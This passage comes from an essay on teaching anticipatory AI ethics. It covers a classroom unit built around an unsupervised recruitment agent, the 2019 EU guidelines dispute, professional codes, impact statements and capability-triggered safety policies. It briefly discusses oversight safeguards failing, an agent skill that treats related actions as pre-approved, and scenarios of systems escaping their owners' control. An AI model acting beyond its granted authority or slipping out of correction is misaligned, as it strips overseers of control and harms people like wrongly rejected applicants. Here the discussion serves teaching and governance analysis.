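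Research on learning doesn't yet show which format is best. The best-known example of the embedded approach is Harvard University's programme of short ethics modules. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that more than 80 percent of students in every pilot course agreed that the sessions were interesting, but this doesn't show how much they learned. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues studied such modules at Northeastern University in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022). Their data suggest that the modules improved students' moral attitudes and left them feeling better prepared for ethical problems at work, though feeling prepared doesn't guarantee that they will handle those problems better.

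*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students who had taken computing ethics scored higher on measures such as personal effectiveness, though the difference was less clear for appreciating diverse perspectives. These students may already have differed from the others, since people who care about ethics are more likely to choose the course.

Students' sense of how prepared they are can also be misleading. After the Oulu course, seven students rated their confidence in dealing with ethical issues on a five-point scale. They averaged 4.14 for current issues and 4.29 for future ones, although the course had spent the least time on the future. The difference amounts to one student choosing a rating one point higher, so it does not show that the students were better prepared for superintelligence than for biased software.

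Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, recommend teaching ethics inside technical courses and call this the most effective approach. But they acknowledge that the field lacks robust evidence about which teaching methods work, so their recommendation should count as an informed opinion. Another important open question is whether students apply what they learned after the ethics session. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes testing this in theoretical computer science courses, where apparently nobody has done so.

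None of these studies compares the three formats or tests how well students reason about future systems. Until one does, a lecturer has to choose mainly by how many students she can reach and how much time she has. If she already teaches a twelve-week ethics course, adding a unit is the easiest way to start.

### A three-session unit

Suppose her class meets twice a week for 75 minutes. A three-session unit would take up an eighth of the course, so she could keep most of her real cases. The unit uses one example throughout, an agent that handles job applications, and varies what the agent can do.

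**Session 1: what may the agent do?** This session adapts the exercise by Wen and colleagues on agent "skills", which are add-ons that contain instructions in ordinary language and sometimes a small program. They gave students three useful skills whose programs were harmless but whose instructions or settings were risky. The instructions in one skill had the agent treat follow-up actions related to its task as already approved. Students who found nothing wrong in the program tended to conclude that the skill was safe.

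The lecturer writes a similar skill for recruitment. It tells the agent to answer routine applications and to treat related actions as approved. Students work through the four steps that Wen and colleagues used:

1. **Scope:** What is the skill for, and what does it contain?
2. **Evidence:** Which words or settings give the agent authority to act?
3. **Risk:** How could that authority harm somebody?
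4. **Recommendation:** Should the employer approve the skill, require changes or reject it?

In a good answer, the student notices that "related actions" could include rejecting an applicant. The student might require the employer to list the permitted actions, record a reason for each rejection and have a recruiter approve it. The class then discusses what the employer, the skill's author and the agent's maker would each owe an applicant the agent wrongly rejected.

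The original exercise gives some reason for optimism. Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after it, and their average confidence in deciding whether to install a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5. But Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets as research data, so nobody knows whether the students' decisions improved as much as their confidence.

**Session 2: what if nobody is watching?** The agent now works for six months without supervision, and the employer has let most of its recruiters go. Students first list the evidence that agents could soon do this and the evidence that they could not. Then they go back to the safeguards from the first session and ask which would still work, which is a small exercise in Lazar's method:

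| Safeguard | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A recruiter approves every rejection | It fails, because too few recruiters are left |
| The agent records a reason for each rejection | It helps only if somebody reads the reasons and can tell whether they are the real ones |
| Applicants can appeal to a person | It works only if the employer keeps somebody who can still judge an application |
| The employer can remove the skill | It remains possible but becomes expensive, because nobody else is ready to do the work |

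The lecturer then returns to the question about Skynet's perfect record, asking whether the employer should drop its last monthly check if the agent has handled 10,000 applications without a known serious error. By a standard statistical rule, after *n* independent cases with no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 serious errors in a million applications.

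Students then look for the assumptions behind the calculation. One is that somebody would have noticed an error, although rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed. Others are that future applications will resemble past ones and that the agent will keep behaving as it has. For homework, students can check whether a professional code settles who is responsible.

In Session 3, the lecturer hands out a one-page scenario in which a system manages staff better than almost any person, most large employers depend on it, and its owner can no longer reliably correct it. The page gives evidence for and against each part of the scenario, including a sceptic's best argument that such a system will not exist within the students' careers.

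Half the class proposes something a government should do now about this possibility. The other half argues that the same money should go to auditing the hiring programs already in use. After 20 minutes they switch sides, so that everyone defends both positions. Each group also has to pass Nordmann's test by explaining why the evidence is strong enough for its proposal. The class spends the last 15 minutes on whether a company may impose even a small risk of irreversible loss of control on people who never agreed to it, a question that does not depend on when such systems arrive.

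**Assessment.** Students write for 40 minutes in class, without AI, because a chatbot can complete most ordinary homework, as Pisan points out. They get a case they have not seen before, such as an agent that orders medicines for a care home, followed by a paragraph in which a much more capable version runs every care home in the region. The lecturer marks four things:

| What she marks | Points | What earns full marks |
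|---|---|---|
| Authority | 5 | Identifying what the agent may do without asking, from its instructions |
| Responsibility | 5 | Explaining who owes what to a resident who gets the wrong medicine |
| The condition | 5 | Stating what would have to become true, with evidence on both sides |
| The response | 5 | Proposing a measure that suits the evidence, and naming a finding that would change it |

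A student who thinks AGI is very unlikely can get all 20 points. A student would lose most of the last ten points for writing that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and that governments must therefore ban agents, or for dismissing the second paragraph as science fiction.

The lecturer can also use the test to find out whether the unit works. She can set a similar case before the first session and have a colleague mark both sets of answers without knowing which came first. If she teaches two groups, one can spend the third session on another agent already in use. If that group does just as well when tested on the more capable system, her students did not need the usual third session to learn this, and she can use the time for an actual case.

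## Professional codes and practice

Professional codes set out how practitioners should behave but seldom specify who is liable when something goes wrong, so they usually don't establish who is responsible for an unsupervised agent. They do show what a profession expects its members to worry about, so whoever drafts one has to decide whether to mention machines that don't exist yet. A group advising the European Commission argued about this until the last hour of the final meeting before it adopted its guidelines.

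### The European guidelines of 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, presented slides at the European Parliament that showed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included a section on "potential longer-term concerns", with three examples. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and need rights. Machines that acted on their own moral judgements might make it harder to hold people responsible. An AGI that improved itself without supervision might lose the values its designers had given it. The draft called all this speculative and recommended only that people invest in reducing the uncertainty. Its reasoning was a little inconsistent,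 because it suggested that the risks might be very improbable but also compared them to "black swans", and a footnote said that science cannot compute the probability of those. Research is a reasonable response in either case.

In a notice above the section, the group warned that it was "highly controversial" among the members and asked the public for comments. More than 500 people commented on the draft. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), reports that the commenters were as divided over AGI and artificial moral agents as the group's experts were. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, objected to the negative tone of the draft as a whole and warned the group not to "encourage alarmists to delay progress".

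The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reported that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. They do not say who told them this, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. They also wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" except for a hint in a footnote, which the final text contradicts:

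| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Section on longer-term concerns | Yes | Yes, one short paragraph |
| Examples | Three in the main text, with a footnote explaining each | Five in a single footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic |
| How the harm could happen | Explained briefly | Not explained |
| Recommendation | Invest in reducing uncertainty about the risks | Keep the concerns in mind and assess them regularly |

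The topic stayed, but the examples moved to a footnote and the explanations were removed. The paragraph did not specify who would carry out the regular assessments. The group could not have done them for long, because its mandate ended in July 2020, according to the European Commission.

The dispute over the long-term section looks at least as much like a disagreement between the present-first and anticipatory views as a victory for lobbyists. Most of the evidence of industry pressure concerns the "red lines" drawn up by Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando, which were uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens. Klöver and Fanta say that industry representatives had that term removed from the document, but name only two opponents of the long-term section, both academics. Smuha adds that members' views on AGI often did not follow their backgrounds, and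 that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disagreed about whether AGI was one. *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the centre, was also a member.

Every member signed the guidelines, and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. Metzinger instead dissented in an April 2019 press article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks, though he also thought them the best in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger write passages that the group did not use, expressed the same disappointment.

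Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders to take the debate away from industry and proposed that the EU spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), however, he still called the basic European idea "goldrichtig", or exactly right.

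Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, wrote that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed artificial consciousness in 2019 and that the subject was now everywhere. Wide discussion of conscious machines doesn't show that they are likely, and he stresses that no theory of consciousness has general acceptance. His most immediate worry now is that many people may wrongly believe present systems are conscious. But he was right that the subject would not go away, and the same is true of AGI. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models, which lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

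### What three codes ask

The Asilomar principles, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the ACM's code of ethics appeared within about two years of each other but treat future systems very differently.

The Future of Life Institute drew up the 23 Asilomar principles at a conference in January 2017, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of participants supported. Five concern longer-term issues, and they include planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, keeping self-improving systems under strict control, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Another is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. This is good advice for sceptics, but the principles include no advice to enthusiasts against assuming that a capability will arrive. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*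 (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), a critique published by the Federation of German Scientists, also gives long-term problems their own chapter.

The IEEE, a large association of engineers, included a chapter on general intelligence and superintelligence in the second draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in December 2017. The chapter recommended that teams look for unintended behaviour before it causes harm, build in safety from the start because adding it later may be much harder, and have review boards examine work on increasingly capable systems. The 2019 edition dropped the chapter. Engineers could follow most of its advice without believing in superintelligence, so they also lost useful guidance on ordinary agents.

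The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, adopted a new code of ethics in 2018. During the revision, members raised concerns about "autonomous machines making ethically significant decisions", according to Communications of the ACM. The code doesn't mention AGI, but several of its provisions would cover a highly capable system. Under the code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, practitioners should reassess them frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. They must report signs of risk and may have to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing. They should also take special care with systems that become part of society's infrastructure.

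Suppose an engineer's employer wants the recruitment agent to work for six months without supervision. The Asilomar principles contain little that applies to this agent. Under the IEEE chapter, she would look for unintended behaviour and ask for a review. The ACM code gives her the clearest ground for refusing, because probably nobody would reassess the risk during those six months. It is also the only one of the three with a procedure for complaints against individuals, which ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decides. However, the committee can act only against ACM members, and an engineer who lost her membership could still work.

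The ACM code leaves a lot to judgement. ACM reported that one of the revision's leaders said the code was not "an algorithm for solving ethical problems". The code also has to last. *ACM Code of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the 2018 revision as the first since 1992, and another 26-year wait would end in 2044. Some professions revise their codes sooner. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers updated its own in April 2026, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026). A code revised as rarely as ACM's should probably not name particular future machines, but it can set duties that grow with a system's power.

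### Impact statements

Codes give general advice, but in 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required researchers to include in each paper a statement of the work's broader impact, including its "future societal consequences". That year, almost two thousand accepted papers included a brief discussion of anticipatory ethics, mostly written by people with no training in it.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements. They covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, but varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the conference's papers and examined how willing researchers were to discuss harms as well as benefits.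 It concluded that researchers needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what they wrote. Both studies examined the text of the statements, so neither could show whether writing one changed anyone's research.

In 2021 the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist that encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer demanded a separate statement. Ethics reviewers examined papers that other reviewers had flagged. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied 231 statements from 2021 and the public ethics reviews. They found that the researchers who wrote the statements disagreed about how much they could do to prevent harm themselves and how much was up to others.

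The conference's later guidance limits how far ahead authors need to look. If a paper improves the quality of generated images, they should mention deepfakes. If it offers a generic way to train neural networks faster, they do not need to, even though the method could also help people make deepfakes. This spares authors from writing the same vague paragraph about every possible misuse. But highly capable systems may come largely from generic improvements, so authors whose papers contribute most to them can have the least to report. A single author can do little about this, but a conference could commission a yearly assessment of the combined effect of all the generic improvements it publishes. That would probably be more informative than thousands of separate paragraphs.

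### Ethicists on the payroll

Companies now employ full-time AI ethicists, most of whom work on systems already in use. Higher Ed Dive describes ethicists who check that an employer's tools comply with the law and the employer's code of conduct, audit the training data for accuracy, and consider whether a person could switch the tool off in the worst case. It cites an estimate that employers post more than 100,000 jobs a year that call for expertise in AI ethics.

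A few philosophers work on more capable systems at the companies that build them. In 2024, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind led a long study of the ethics of advanced AI assistants. Amanda Askell of Anthropic was the main author of the company's "constitution", published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in late 2025, also wrote parts of it. These philosophers have the influence over design that Lazar thinks ethicists should use.

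Employees who work on AI ethics also depend on the company they may need to criticise. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote publicly that the kind of technology it is building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Anthropic concedes in its constitution that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The company evidently tolerates strong general doubts, but outsiders can less easily learn whether an employee could stop a particular product, which would cost it far more than allowing such statements.

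In the best-known conflict between an AI ethicist and her employer, Google asked Timnit Gebru in November 2020 to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She left in early December. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. Employees still resign to speak freely. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the *New York Times*.

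The law now protects some of this dissent. Since January 2026, California has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to punish employees who assess critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. An ethicist who discovers that an AI hiring agent scores women lower would have to rely on other laws for protection. Here, unusually, legislators have protected warnings about future catastrophe better than warnings about present harm. The difference is unjustified, because companies have the same motive to suppress both.

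Metzinger's definition of ethics washing suggests a way to judge these jobs. Christoph Lütge, who headed a Facebook-funded research centre in Munich, replied that outcomes matter more than a company's motives. By that standard, a company that employs an ethicist should be able to name a release it delayed or changed on her advice. If it can't name one after several years, her work may be helping its reputation more than the public.

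### Rules that wait for a capability

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found that 98 percent of its 51 respondents agreed that companies trying to build AGI should test models for dangerous capabilities before release. It noted that best practices for these companies had not yet emerged. Over the next year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy that requires the company to add protections before going further if tests show that a model has reached a stated capability, such as giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

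These rules concern dangers that may never materialise, so they can look like the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann attacked. The two work differently:

| Nordmann's slide | Capability-triggered rule |
|---|---|
| The technology might be possible | A model might gain a dangerous ability |
| Nobody has shown that it is impossible | The company tests for the ability |
| So it is coming | The test finds it, or does not |
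| So we must act now as if it were here | The company adds safeguards only if the ability may be present |

Unlike the slide, which drops the condition, the rule requires more than tests only if the condition is met. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a novice make a weapon can accept the rule, because she expects it to require only the tests. The response also depends on the evidence, as Nordmann would want.

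Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 is a difficult case. The company had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold for weapons, only that it could no longer rule this out. That resembles the second step of the slide, in which a lack of disproof counts as a reason to act. But tests had shown the model to be closer to the threshold than earlier models, and Anthropic responded only by improving security and filtering certain requests. Acting on such evidence is sensible when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger.

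The rules still require some forecasting. Someone has to think of a dangerous ability before anyone can test for it, and companies have to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a company tests its agents every six months, and the length of the tasks they can handle doubles every four months. By the next test, they could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the company expects danger at 30 days of unsupervised work, it should therefore set its trigger at about 11 days.

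A more serious weakness is that companies can rewrite their own rules. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping would achieve little if less careful companies carried on. That may be true, but the promise still failed under the competitive pressure it needed to withstand. Only a law, or an agreement that the companies can't change by themselves, would bind them under that pressure.

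Conditional rules are older than these policies and are also used for risks that are not catastrophic. Under guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring procedure generally counts as evidence of discrimination if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. If a recruitment agent advances 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the ratio is 0.76, below the threshold, and the employer would need to explain the difference. Even the European experts agreed in their draft that the more autonomy an AI system has, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This rule would apply to an AGI whether or not people agree that one is coming.

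### Duties for an engineer, a reviewer and an adviser

These codes and practices suggest the following duties for the company that sells the recruitment agent. The last column shows whether someone who holds the present-first view has reason to accept each one. Someone who holds the anticipatory view could accept them all.

| Who | Duty | Present-first view |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | List what the agent may do without asking, and test that a person can stop it | Yes |
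| Engineer | Repeat the tests for bias and safety whenever the agent gains a new ability | Yes |
| Engineer | Report signs of risk in writing, and go further if managers ignore them | Yes |
| Reviewer | Ask for evidence of a paper's claimed benefits as well as its harms | Yes |
| Reviewer | Ask whether a generic method could make unsupervised systems much more capable | Probably not |
| Ethics adviser | Before release, write down which test results would stop it and who decides | Yes, for abilities the agent may soon have |
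| Ethics adviser | Obtain a contract that allows her to reach the board and to publish disagreement | Yes |
| Ethics adviser | Set triggers for abilities that no current system is close to having | Probably not |
| Ethics adviser | Review the evidence on longer-term concerns once a year and report to a named person | Perhaps, if it takes little time |

An applicant would notice the duties that both views support. She can find out why the agent rejected her, and a recruiter can stop the agent, whether or not anybody at the company has thought about superintelligence. But the employer has to keep some recruiters, and an engineer who reports her manager may lose her job even where the law protects her.

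The disputed duties take time from people who could be checking rejections. A reviewer who has one evening for each paper can hardly work out what a faster training method will lead to, so the conference should take on that question. An adviser can more easily spare a day or two a year to consider whether agents have come closer to escaping their operators' control, or whether the evidence on AI consciousness has changed. The European guidelines called for regular assessments of this kind, and the adviser could start by finding out who is responsible for them.
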